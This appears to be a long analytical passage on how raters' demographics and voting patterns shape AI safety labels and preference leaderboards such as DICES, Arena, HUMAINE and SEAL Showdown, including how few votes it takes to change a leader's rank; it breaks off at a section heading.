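One DICES conversation shows how a group's share of the rater pool could decide a label. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) reports that 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

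Suppose an evaluator recruited only White and Black raters. With equal numbers of each, 53% would call the reply unsafe. With 80% White raters and 20% Black raters, 43% would. "Unsafe" loses its majority when White raters make up more than about 59% of the pool.

The real pool was more varied, and neither the Black nor the White raters decided its verdict. The share calling the reply unsafe would have been 56% without the Black raters and 66% without the White raters. Of the other 56 raters, who were Asian, Latine or multiracial, 64% called it unsafe, which is much closer to the Black raters' rate than to the White raters'.

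However, White raters were only 24% of this pool. Reweighting it to match a target population that is 60% White, roughly the share among US adults, would lower the unsafe rate to 48%, no longer a majority. But this estimate depends heavily on 25 people and has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is too uncertain to show whether most of the population would call the reply unsafe.

The example was also selected. If White and Black raters had identical views, a gap this wide would still appear by chance in about one in 50 conversations that were as evenly split, so a dataset of 350 could contain several. The conversation's subject makes a real difference plausible here, and Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters' sensitivity reflects generations of racial violence. But the example doesn't show how common such gaps are.

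Small panels would make the outcome less predictable. With five raters, a typical panel size, and a majority vote, a panel drawn at random from people like the whole pool would call the reply unsafe about 66% of the time. Five White raters would do so about 25% of the time, and five Black raters about 83%.

### Separating a group's views from its members' habits

A group of 25 can look strict because it happens to include a few very strict people. To separate the two effects, Homan and colleagues used a *multilevel model*, which estimates each rater's personal strictness and each conversation's harmfulness along with the effects of group membership:

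tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + rater's own strictness + conversation's own harmfulness + effects of race, gender, age and education

They applied it to 101,286 verdicts from the 350 conversations and the companion set of 990. Some versions of the model also let the effect of gender, age or education vary by race.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations of the two did. In the 2023 version of the analysis, Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call one unsafe. Analyzing all women together would have averaged these two tendencies.

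Such a difference can change the verdict even when the vote is far from close, if one objection is enough to label an answer unsafe. In one phase of the data, the model's estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating was below 12.5% for men of most racial groups. Suppose it is 12% in one group and 6% in another. A majority rule gives "safe" whichever group supplies the raters. Under an any-violation rule, a panel of five from the stricter group would label the answer unsafe 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the more lenient group.

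Group membership left much of the variation in verdicts unexplained. The model with combined effects explained about 60% of the variation. Demographics and the phase of data collection explained about 30%, and individual raters and conversations explained the rest of that 60%. Allowing race to interact with other characteristics improved the model's fit only slightly.

Several estimates are also uncertain because the groups were small. Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school appeared 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to object, but the 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.79 to 15.71. The study had only ten Indigenous raters in total. Nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India, so the model can't separate the effects of ethnicity and country. The estimates indicate that younger raters were stricter, although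 one passage of the paper reverses the effect. Older raters were stricter on the lynching reply, which 67% of those in Generation X or older called unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

### Larger pools and political groups

DICES has many raters per conversation but few in each group. D3, a dataset of social media posts, has 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions. About 24 people rated how offensive each of its 4,554 posts was on a five-point scale, and Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as "offensive".

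Far more groups had statistically significant results in this larger pool than in DICES. The GAI was 1.361 for raters from sub-Saharan Africa, 1.307 for North Americans and 1.222 for Western Europeans, and all three results remained significant after correction. The GAI for people aged 18 to 30 also remained significant, though it was only 1.068. In DICES, Latine women's GAI of 1.196 did not. A larger pool makes smaller differences detectable, so the longer list of significant groups doesn't mean that the blocs are stronger.

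The highest GAI, 2.225, belonged to raters over 50 from what the dataset calls the Sinosphere. It is high because they agreed with outsiders almost not at all (0.061), though they also agreed little with each other (0.137). The GAI was 1.002 for the Sinosphere as a whole and 0.405 for its raters aged 30 to 50, so an evaluator who compared only regions would have found nothing unusual. But each region supplied only about three raters per post, so raters who shared both a region and an age band seldom judged the same posts. The estimates for such narrow groups therefore rest on fewer comparisons than the size of the dataset suggests.

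Pandita and colleagues measured cohesion among Democrats, Republicans and Independents who had judged 2,338 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Even on these political comments, members of the two parties were less cohesive than Independents, who agreed most both with one another (alpha 0.208) and with outsiders (0.178). Republicans agreed least with one another (0.139). The researchers suggest that both parties contain moderates as well as people who take offence more readily, and that Independents include fewer of the latter.

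Democrats were less likely than Republicans to take offense at a comment that insulted Democrats while complaining about how Covid-19 deaths were counted. It was offensive to 66% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans and all the Independents. Since a majority of every group called it offensive, the political mix of the pool would have changed the percentage but not the label. The mix also would not have changed the label for a comment attacking Donald Trump's sons, which 83% of both Democrats and Republicans found offensive.

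Verdicts did diverge on other comments. Chance-corrected agreement between Democrats' majority verdicts and everyone else's was 0.321, and for Democratic women it was only 0.085. Some of this divergence is probably noise, because one or two people can change a small group's majority verdict.

The researchers also analysed 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and several patterns reversed. Democratic men's GAI fell from 1.152 for the YouTube comments to 0.635 for these, while Independent men's rose from 1.103 to 1.506. With five raters per comment, a political group's "majority" was often one person. Both datasets contain people's comments, not chatbots' answers, and they provide little evidence for a stable political bloc that evaluators could expect to find in other tasks.

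Pandita and colleagues also tested whether other raters could stand in for a group by guessing its opinions. Independents' guesses matched Republican majority verdicts with a score of 0.354 and Democrats' guesses with a score of 0.247, both lower than the 0.394 for the other raters' own opinions. Guesses about Democrats did only slightly better than other raters' own opinions. The groups differ in size, so these scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give an evaluator little reason to replace missing raters with predictions of what they would say.

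### Judging images for harm

Image ratings can test whether the DICES groups reappear when the material changes. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate about 1,000 images, each shown with the text prompt that produced it. About 32 people rated each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

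| Raters | GAI, DICES conversations | GAI, images |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Latine | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| White women | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Men | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.92 | 1.04 |

Most groups' cohesion differed between the DICES conversations and the images. White women agreed with each other less than with outsiders on the conversations, but more on the images. Latine raters were the most cohesive racial group in DICES but did not stand out on the images. Black raters were the only broad group whose GAI for images remained significant after correction. The figure was higher for younger Black raters, at 1.38 for Generation Z and 1.29 for millennials. A group's cohesion in one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will be cohesive in another.

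The groups' average scores differed too. On harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. The three age groups were almost identical. These differences are small compared with the variation among individuals. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

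The raters came in equal numbers from five ethnic groups. If the White share rose from 20% to 60% and the other four groups split the rest equally, the average harm score would fall from 0.96 to 0.87 on the five-step scale. That is a small shift for such a large change in the pool, but it is an average across images, and the groups may have differed much more on some images and not at all on others.

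The wording of the question had a larger effect. When Rastogi and colleagues asked about harm to other people rather than to the raters themselves, White raters' average rose from 0.77 to 1.15 and Black raters' from 1.20 to 1.35, so the gap between them shrank from 0.43 to 0.20. The gap between men and women fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Evidently, many people who weren't troubled by an image recognised that someone else might be. An evaluator can therefore make a group's view look more or less distinctive by choosing whose harm to ask about.

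Trained experts differed more visibly from the crowd. For a quarter of the images, most of the five experts said "safe" while the crowd's rating was unsafe. The disagreement was greatest for images that stereotyped people. In DICES, by contrast, the expert was usually stricter than the crowd. Experts who share a policy and training can act as a bloc, but whether they are stricter or more lenient than the public depends on the material.

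However, the researchers gave priority to images that had divided the experts. Three-to-two splits made up about 8% of the original collection but 30% of the study's images. To compare the crowd with the experts, the researchers also used the higher of each crowd rater's two harm scores, which made "unsafe" more likely. A quarter is therefore probably an overestimate for ordinary images.

### Different uses of the same scale

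Groups can also reach different verdicts because they use a 0-to-4 scale differently. Suppose two groups rank five images identically, but one gives them scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other gives 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. If a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe, the first group rejects two images and the second rejects one. Rastogi and colleagues found that Black raters gave scores of 3 or 4 most often and White raters least often, so a cut-off at 3 counts a larger share of Black raters' scores as unsafe.

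Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) propose two measures in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* to separate how a group uses a scale from how well it recognises severity. Both compare the group's scores with a yes-or-no reference, which can come from trained raters or from the rest of the crowd.

*Monotonic precision area* measures whether items with higher scores are more likely to be violations. For each score, the evaluator calculates the share of items with that score that the reference labels unsafe. Suppose the shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The measure adds up the increases from each lower score to each higher one and divides by the largest possible total, which gives 0.6. If 30% of items were unsafe at every score, the result would be 0, because the scores would carry no information. If a higher score has a lower share of unsafe items, the measure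 subtracts a penalty.

*Weighted recall area* is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose a group scores 60% of safe items 0 and the other 40% 1, and scores half of unsafe items 1 and the other half 2. An unsafe item with a 2 outranks every safe item, and one with a 1 outranks the 60% that scored 0, so the weighted recall area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. This group recognises most violations, but a cut-off at 3 would count all its ratings as safe.

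The measures help show whether a lenient group sees less harm or only uses lower numbers, but not which group is right. If the reference comes from trained raters, a group that sincerely rejects those raters' guidelines will score badly. Mishra and colleagues suggest using the measures to select responsive raters from each group. This would keep each group's share the same but could remove the members who differ most from the reference.

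### How often would the verdict change?

Agreement between individual raters is a poor guide to whether a group changes the verdict. In DICES, White raters as a whole had a GAI of only 0.908, so they don't look like a bloc, yet their majority verdicts differed from other raters' more than those of any other racial group. This is probably because they said "safe" more often. XRR largely ignores a difference in strictness because it corrects for each group's own mix of verdicts, but the difference still affects majority labels, since a stricter group reaches 50% "unsafe" votes on more conversations.

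Voting agreement measures this difference by comparing majority verdicts. Prabhakaran and colleagues report it for each group in DICES, and we can use it to estimate how often a group's majority differs from everyone else's. If about a third of majority verdicts are "unsafe", two unrelated lists of verdicts would differ on 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44% of conversations. White raters' voting agreement was 0.552, so their majority differed on about (1 − 0.552) × 44% = 20% of conversations.

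| Group | Raters | Voting agreement with everyone else | Approximate share of conversations with a different majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.552 | 20% |
| Asian | 21 | 0.740 | 12% |
| Latine | 22 | 0.747 | 11% |
| Black | 23 | 0.796 | 9% |
| Generation Z | 49 | 0.776 | 10% |
| Women | 57 | 0.800 | 9% |

The percentages depend on the share of majority verdicts that are "unsafe". If that share is between a quarter and a half, the estimates range from 17% to 22% for White raters and from about 8% to 13% for the other groups.

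Any group of the same size would show some of this divergence. Black raters' voting agreement was slightly above the median for random groups and Latine raters' was slightly below it, so a random group of about 22 people would differ from the rest on roughly 10% of conversations. Only the White raters' result remained significant after correction. Their majority differed about twice as often as a random group's would, and the excess, roughly one conversation in ten, probably reflects White raters' greater leniency.

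Given these figures, changing the White share of the DICES pool could change the majority verdict on at most about 20% of the conversations, even if the pool went from entirely White to entirely non-White. On the rest, White and non-White raters fall on the same side of 50%, so any mixture of the two does too.

A realistic change in the pool's makeup would affect fewer verdicts. Each conversation on which the majorities differ has its own tipping point, the White share at which the full pool's verdict changes. For the lynching reply, it is 53%. If the tipping points were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, raising the White share from 24% to 60% would change about 7% of all verdicts, and raising it by 10 points would change about 2%. These are rough estimates because the real tipping points may be bunched together, but they are more useful than the GAI to someone deciding whether to recruit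 a different pool.

Replacing the crowd with experts would change more labels than any of these adjustments, since the DICES expert and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. But changing even a few percent of labels can matter. In a set of 10,000 safety labels, 2% is 200, and those 200 would come from the topics on which the groups disagree most. A chatbot trained on the labels could learn one group's standard for those topics.

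## Do preference leaderboards contain blocs that nobody organised?

Preference leaderboards contain groups of voters who rank AI models differently, and the clearest divides are by language and age. There is only weak evidence that these groups are tightly united. The study with the strongest claims relies partly on rankings fitted to very few votes, and where a leaderboard records who votes, the groups agree on most of the order. But even loose groups can change the order when models' scores are as close together as Arena's.

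### Splitting Arena's votes by language

Moondra and colleagues grouped Arena votes on 52 models by language. They kept 89,193 votes with a winner and counted each of 19,375 ties as half a win for both models. They fitted one global Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings for each language, language family and type of task with at least 50 votes, and for combinations such as creative writing in Portuguese. This produced almost 390 rankings.

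A ranking *covers* a vote if it gives the winning model a probability of winning at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the global ranking covers only 10.3% of the votes. With a looser threshold (about 65%, judging by the paper's charts), it covers 21%, while at least one ranking in a set of five covers over 96%. The paper concludes that the vast majority of users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

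The top five models in the global ranking also moved an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for language families. Grok 4 was third globally but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. If the family rankings were unrelated to the global one, the top five would have moved more than 20 places on average, so the rankings agree to some extent even at face value.

### Why most votes cancel

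Moondra and colleagues also found that most votes cancel out against someone else's opposite vote on the same pair. The share is given as "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract, but as 72.28% of the votes that named a winner in the introduction. Including ties in the total doesn't explain the difference, since that would reduce the share to 59%.

Either figure could come from an electorate with no blocs. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of A's, so 72% of the votes cancel. A cancellation rate of 72% therefore means the winning model took about 64% of the votes on an average pair of models. Voters with identical tastes would produce the same result if each picked the better model 64% of the time and made a mistake or saw an unusual pair of answers the other 36%.

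Arena's choice of pairs adds to the cancellation. The platform more often pairs models of similar rank, because those votes are the most useful for ranking them, and nearly all votes between two equally good models cancel. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it doesn't explain why preferences vary by language. They are right, but the case for blocs then depends on the comparison between languages and gets no support from the cancellation.

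The paper's description of the top 50 models as "statistically indistinguishable" is also too strong. It rests on the 50-point gap in Arena's live ranking and a win probability of 0.53, which is wrong because a formula in the appendix uses e (about 2.718) where the Elo scale uses 10. The correct probability is 0.57, and about 200 direct votes are enough to tell that from an even split, so voters can distinguish the models even though they are closely matched.

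The gap is much wider in the older votes that the paper analyses. The first model scores 1144 and the fiftieth 876, which gives the first an 82% chance of beating the fiftieth. The formula with e can't be right for these scores, because it would give the best model only a 67% chance against the worst. The global ranking gave probabilities of at least 70% on a tenth of the votes, which would be impossible under that formula.

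### How small groups exaggerate their differences

Grouping votes by language widens the spread of scores, which is the gap between the best and worst models, by two orders of magnitude. This is the abstract's main evidence that voters within a language agree. Moondra and colleagues interpret a wide spread as a sign of agreement because a model can pull far ahead only if nearly everyone prefers it.

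A wide spread can also arise by chance in a small group. If two equally good models meet three times, one of them wins all three a quarter of the time. The Bradley–Terry strengths that best fit a 3–0 record are infinitely far apart, so the published gap depends on where the fitting software stops. Each of 52 models appears about twice on average in a group of 50 votes, so perfect records are common. A spread a hundred times as wide as the global spread of 277 points would imply odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one between the best and worst models, which no group of voters could have demonstrated.

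Such groups also leave many models with no link between them. It takes at least 51 votes to connect 52 models through shared opponents. In the paper's example of creative writing in Italian, a version of Llama 4 beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat one of Amazon's Nova models, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fitted ranking still puts all four in order. Grok 4 may rank last in Afro-Asiatic languages for a similar reason, since it was one of the last three models in the data to come out and had little time to collect votes in less common languages.

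To separate agreement from chance, one can fit rankings to random groups of votes. Moondra and colleagues did this and report that the language groups had substantially wider spreads than the random ones, which is some evidence that language matters. But the comparison appears only in charts, without numbers, and the text doesn't give the size of the random groups. A random group of 5,000 votes would have a narrow spread whether or not languages differ, so the comparison is fair only if each random group is the same size as the language group it is compared with.

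The paper also scores each group's ranking on the votes used to fit it. A ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable gaps, which is enough to reproduce most of the results in a group of 50 votes even if every voter tossed a coin. The global ranking has the same number of gaps but is fitted to 89,193 votes, which is far too many to reproduce in this way. A better test would be to fit a German ranking to half of the German votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the global ranking does.

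### Do five rankings reveal five clusters?

The comparison between 96% and 21% is less informative than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if it fits any of the five rankings. A ranking that lists the 52 models in random order, with gaps of at least 108 points between neighbours, gives each model at least a 65% chance against every model below it. Such a ranking covers about half of all votes by chance, so five drawn independently cover about 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97%.

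Two rankings are enough to cover every vote, whatever the voters think, because the winner of any vote ranks above the loser in either a given order or its exact reverse. The global ranking does badly in this comparison because its gaps are modest, as they should be when most contests are close.

At the 65% threshold, one method selected the rankings for Thai, creativity in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic, and specialist knowledge in Romanian. If these rankings represented real clusters of users, one would expect to find English among them. An English speaker's vote may agree with the Romanian ranking, but that doesn't show that the person shares Romanian voters' tastes. Showing this would require assigning the person to a cluster from some of their votes and then predicting their other votes, which is impossible here because the data don't identify voters.

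Larger groups provide more reliable evidence. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes into only four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but performed noticeably worse in some languages. To improve the result in the worst-served group, they had to mix it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

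Even a real difference in votes between languages may not reflect a difference in taste. As in the earlier example of a model that writes poor Arabic, voters may be reacting to bad answers that English speakers would also reject if they could read them. An average dominated by other languages will still mislead people who use the affected language. Publishing a ranking for each language would help them, but recruiting voters with different opinions wouldn't.

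### Age matters most on HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies. Prolific knows who its voters are, so it can compare groups directly. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the leaderboard's first results, from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. The researchers recruited them from 22 overlapping groups, defined within each country by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

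Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, with at least three exchanges before they could vote. They then chose a winner, or declared a tie, overall and on four separate qualities. Leaving aside ties and a scaling factor, the statistical model extends Bradley–Terry with a term for the voter's groups:

advantage of A over B = difference in general skill + difference in the voter's group adjustments

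Each AI model has an adjustment for each age band, ethnicity and political affiliation. Someone who is under 35, Hispanic and a Democrat contributes to three of them. The fitting procedure pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the votes consistently support them, which guards against the exaggerated gaps that small groups produce. The researchers then average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in census data, which statisticians call post-stratification.

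A model's position in a typical age group's ranking differed from its overall position by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older groups and overall.

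Chance explains some of this movement, because neighbouring models have similar scores. But the 22 groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved models about as much between ethnic or political groups as between age groups. The extra movement between age groups is therefore probably real. It is also limited, since two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9 places on average.

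A leaderboard that attracts young voters could still have noticeably wrong ratings. Suppose a model scores 40 points above its usual level with people under 35, at that level with people aged 35 to 55, and 40 points below it with people over 55. If 60% of a site's voters are under 35 and 10% are over 55, the model's rating rises by 20 points. In a population where those shares are 30% and 35%, it falls by 2. This 22-point difference is about three times the gap between first and second place in the Arena ranking described earlier.

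On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", one of HUMAINE's four qualities, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the choice of overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to compare the models' safety. Discarding ties would increase a bloc's share of the votes. If 5% of voters always pick the same model as safer and the rest declare a tie 65% of the time, the bloc supplies 13% of the votes that remain.

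### Weak predictors of people, strong enough to move ranks

Prolific's later report, *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. It also describes systematic differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain, and the reverse is true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models.

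Both findings can be true. Suppose two groups of equal size compare models A and B, and A wins 55% of the votes in one group and 45% in the other. A voter's group then explains only 1% of the variation in votes and barely helps predict an individual's choice. But A leads by 35 rating points in one group and trails by 35 in the other, and that 70-point difference is larger than the gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena in May 2026.

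The 1% figure is also based on narrower evidence than the report sometimes implies. It comes from how much people wrote in their comments and how they judged, such as whether they rated one model better on every quality or accepted a trade-off. Neither is the same as choosing a particular model. Styles of judging were quite stable, with people repeating their own style 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. But two people can share a style and support opposite models, so people with the same style don't necessarily form a voting bloc.

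Prolific found that a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, much more than between demographic groups. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the company works out the style from the same ratings that record the win, so the style label, unlike a person's age, partly describes the vote itself.

### Mixture models found no hidden voter types

Demographic categories may be the wrong ones if, for example, the real divide is between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Prolific looked for such hidden types by using mixture models, like those described earlier, to help predict which answer a person would choose. Its predictors were right about 66% of the time, and the mixture models "gave no lift". Giving a language-model judge the person's own past reasoning changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point.

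These methods should have worked if HUMAINE's voters belonged to a few sharply opposed camps and Prolific had enough votes from each person to identify their camp. The methods' failure is therefore evidence against a sharply divided version of Moondra and colleagues' five clusters, at least among British and American voters. Prolific reports that people who name a winner mostly agree on which answer was better.

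But the mixture models had little data on most participants. HUMAINE has 50,769 votes that named a winner, from 23,707 people, or about two each. Only 9,681 people made two or more comparisons, and 2,386 made five or more. A single vote between two AI models isn't enough to assign someone to a class in a mixture model. Prolific also gives no figures for this test, so it is hard to say how large a bloc would have to be for the method to find it.

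The 66% limit doesn't show whether there are blocs either. If 60% of people always preferred the first of two answers and 40% always preferred the second, a predictor that didn't know who was voting could be right only 60% of the time. The limit would be the same if everyone had a weak preference for the first answer and chose it 60% of the time. Prolific plans to ask people to repeat comparisons, which would distinguish these cases because people with weak preferences would change their answers more often than people with firm ones.

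Prolific has a commercial interest in these results. It employs the three researchers who wrote the HUMAINE paper, and Sacra's investor research piece *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* places the company in the market for human data used to train AI models. A finding that anonymous voting misses important groups favours a company that supplies voters with known characteristics. The later finding that demographics explain little is less convenient for that business, although Prolific's proposed next step, psychological profiles of participants, would also require people it can contact again.

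Its participants signed up for paid studies and are not a random sample of the public. As with the vaccine surveys, census weights may not remove the resulting bias.

### SEAL Showdown and a different set of volunteers

Scale AI, a company that sells training data produced by human contributors, launched another leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. The votes come from contributors on its Outlier platform, and Scale AI says it can verify each user's country, education, profession, language and age. It reports users in more than 100 countries, across 70 languages and 200 professional fields. As on Arena, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* describes an Elo-based score with confidence intervals.

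These voters also chose to take part. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), participation is unpaid, but contributors regard it as a perk because it gives them free access to expensive models. People who do piecework for an AI company and then chat with its models in their own time may be more varied than Arena's visitors, but their tastes could still differ from those of people who rarely use AI.

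The three leaderboards agree about some models and disagree sharply about others. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in the Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed, first on HUMAINE, and joint third in a March 2026 table from Scale AI's Showdown that included newer models. Magistral Medium was in the group just behind the top two on HUMAINE but last of 52 in the Arena data. The Arena data put o3 fourth, DeepSeek R1 sixth and Claude Sonnet 4 outside the top fifteen, whereas Showdown ranked Claude Sonnet 4 above both o3 and DeepSeek R1.

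These reversals are larger than the typical difference between age groups within HUMAINE, but the voters may not be the cause. The sites also differ in prompts, conversation length, model settings and statistical methods. For instance, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for writing style, while Moondra and colleagues' ranking does not. When Showdown's users placed GPT-5 unexpectedly low, Scale AI examined the model's thinking effort, the type of task and the evaluation setting as possible reasons. To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to people from each site.

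### Who votes on Arena?

Descriptions of Arena's voters mostly agree that they are unusually interested in technology. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Willison (2025) called them "a large community of model enthusiasts". Petrova and colleagues criticise the site for relying on anonymous, self-selected voters, and Scale AI makes a similar criticism in arguing for its own product. Both compete with Arena, but the point holds whatever their motives.

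The prompts offer indirect evidence. In slides from 2024, the founders of *Chatbot Arena* reported that 280,000 of its 1.5 million votes, or 19%, were on coding. On HUMAINE, technical assistance made up 2.4% of conversations, while health, the most common subject, made up 12.9%. The categories don't match exactly, and people paid to chat about anything may not bring the work tasks they would take to a free tool. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that programmers had much more weight on Arena than they would in a sample of the public.

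That evidence may no longer describe the site. Contrary Research put Arena's total at over 3.5 million votes in September 2025, and Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million the following June. If both figures count the same kind of vote, about 96% of the total arrived in those nine months. The vote totals don't show whether the newcomers made the electorate more like the general public or came from the same technical circles as earlier voters.

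### Does AutoEval carry old leanings forward?

In 2026 Arena began to publish provisional scores for new models before enough people had voted on them. The system, AutoEval, uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena describes four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts, with their answers, from recent contests.
2. The new AI model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
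3. The reward model gives each answer a score and converts the difference into a probability of winning.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

The reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who reads it. It therefore learns the combined taste of past voters, weighted by how often they voted. If programmers cast too many votes, their preferences will count too much even in the scores of models that no programmer has tried. The sampled prompts carry over the same imbalance.

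Recording probabilities also keeps AutoEval from overcounting the majority. Suppose 60% of past voters preferred detailed answers and 40% preferred short ones. When two answers differ only in length, a well-calibrated reward model gives the detailed one a 60% chance of winning, so AutoEval records 0.6 of a win for it and 0.4 for the short one. If AutoEval gave a whole vote to the likelier winner, the minority would lose every such contest.

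AutoEval probably passes on the preferences of some blocs better than others. Its reward model can recognise a style that voters like in any new answer, but it can pick up support for a particular company only if that company's answers have something in common. AutoEval can also pass on a preference shared by nearly everyone. On HUMAINE, for example, Prolific found that the more flattering answer won slightly more often, even after allowing for the strength of the models. An increase of one standard deviation in flattery, as scored by a language model, raised the odds of winning by 12%, equivalent to about 20 Elo points.

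Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the human-vote ranking at more than 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. These results are good evidence that AutoEval predicts how Arena's voters will vote. But the test can't reveal a leaning that those voters had both before and after April, because a reward model that predicted their votes accurately would also reproduce any distortion in them.

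If a bloc leaves the site, a reward model trained on its votes will keep favouring the answers that bloc preferred until newer votes outweigh the bloc's. Arena acknowledges that preferences drift and that training has to combine older votes with recent ones. It also labels AutoEval scores and updates them once enough people have voted, so an outdated bias should fade from the public leaderboard.

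The correction depends on people getting to vote. Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before paying for a full evaluation with human voters. If a developer has ten versions of a model and submits only the three with the best AutoEval scores, human votes will not correct the scores of the other seven. Those seven could include a version that most of the public would have liked but past Arena voters would not.

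## How few coordinated votes can change a leaderboard?

In simulations based on past Arena votes, a few hundred to a few thousand coordinated votes moved an AI model by several places. Voters would need many more visits than that, because the site chooses which models they see and each model appears in only a small share of contests. When two models are nearly tied for first, as few as two votes can decide which ranks higher. There is no public record of anyone successfully rigging a major AI leaderboard with coordinated votes.

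### A lead that depended on two votes

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody tries to manipulate it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing only two changed it.

In both votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to write an installable Python package, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Without those losses, that version overtook the GPT-4 version just ahead of it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it preferred GPT-4's both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may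 have mis-clicked or not paid attention.

The dataset contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes and far more sets of three or four, so the researchers couldn't test every combination. They used an approximation to find promising candidates, then checked them exactly:

1. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. For each vote, they estimated how much the gap between two chosen models would change if that vote counted for slightly less.
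3. They deleted the votes with the largest estimated effects in the direction that would reverse the order.
4. They fitted the model again without those votes and checked whether the order had changed.

The estimate in the second step depends on how surprising the vote was. If a model had a 90% chance of winning and lost, the result is 0.9 below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. Deleting a loss to a much weaker model therefore raises the model's score almost twice as much as deleting a loss to an equal one.

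The exact check rules out false alarms, but the method can still miss a fragile ranking because it adds up the effects of individual votes, and some votes matter only in combination.

| Dataset | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
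| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In MT-bench, 58 skilled raters compared six models on 80 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that its ranking is harder to change than the Arena's because of its expert raters and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also had fewer models and a wider gap at the top. When the researchers removed the four models just behind the leader from the Arena data, changing the leader required deleting 63 votes instead of 2.

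Percentages of all votes also exaggerate the contrast between Arena and MT-bench. The Arena data covered 64 models, so an average model appeared in about 1,800 votes, compared with about 1,100 on MT-bench. The 63 deletions on Arena are therefore 3.5% of an average model's votes, and the 92 on MT-bench are about 8%. The Arena leaders appeared more often than average, so the real difference is somewhat larger, but still far smaller than the 800-fold difference implied by the table.

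### Why fragility does not reveal a bloc

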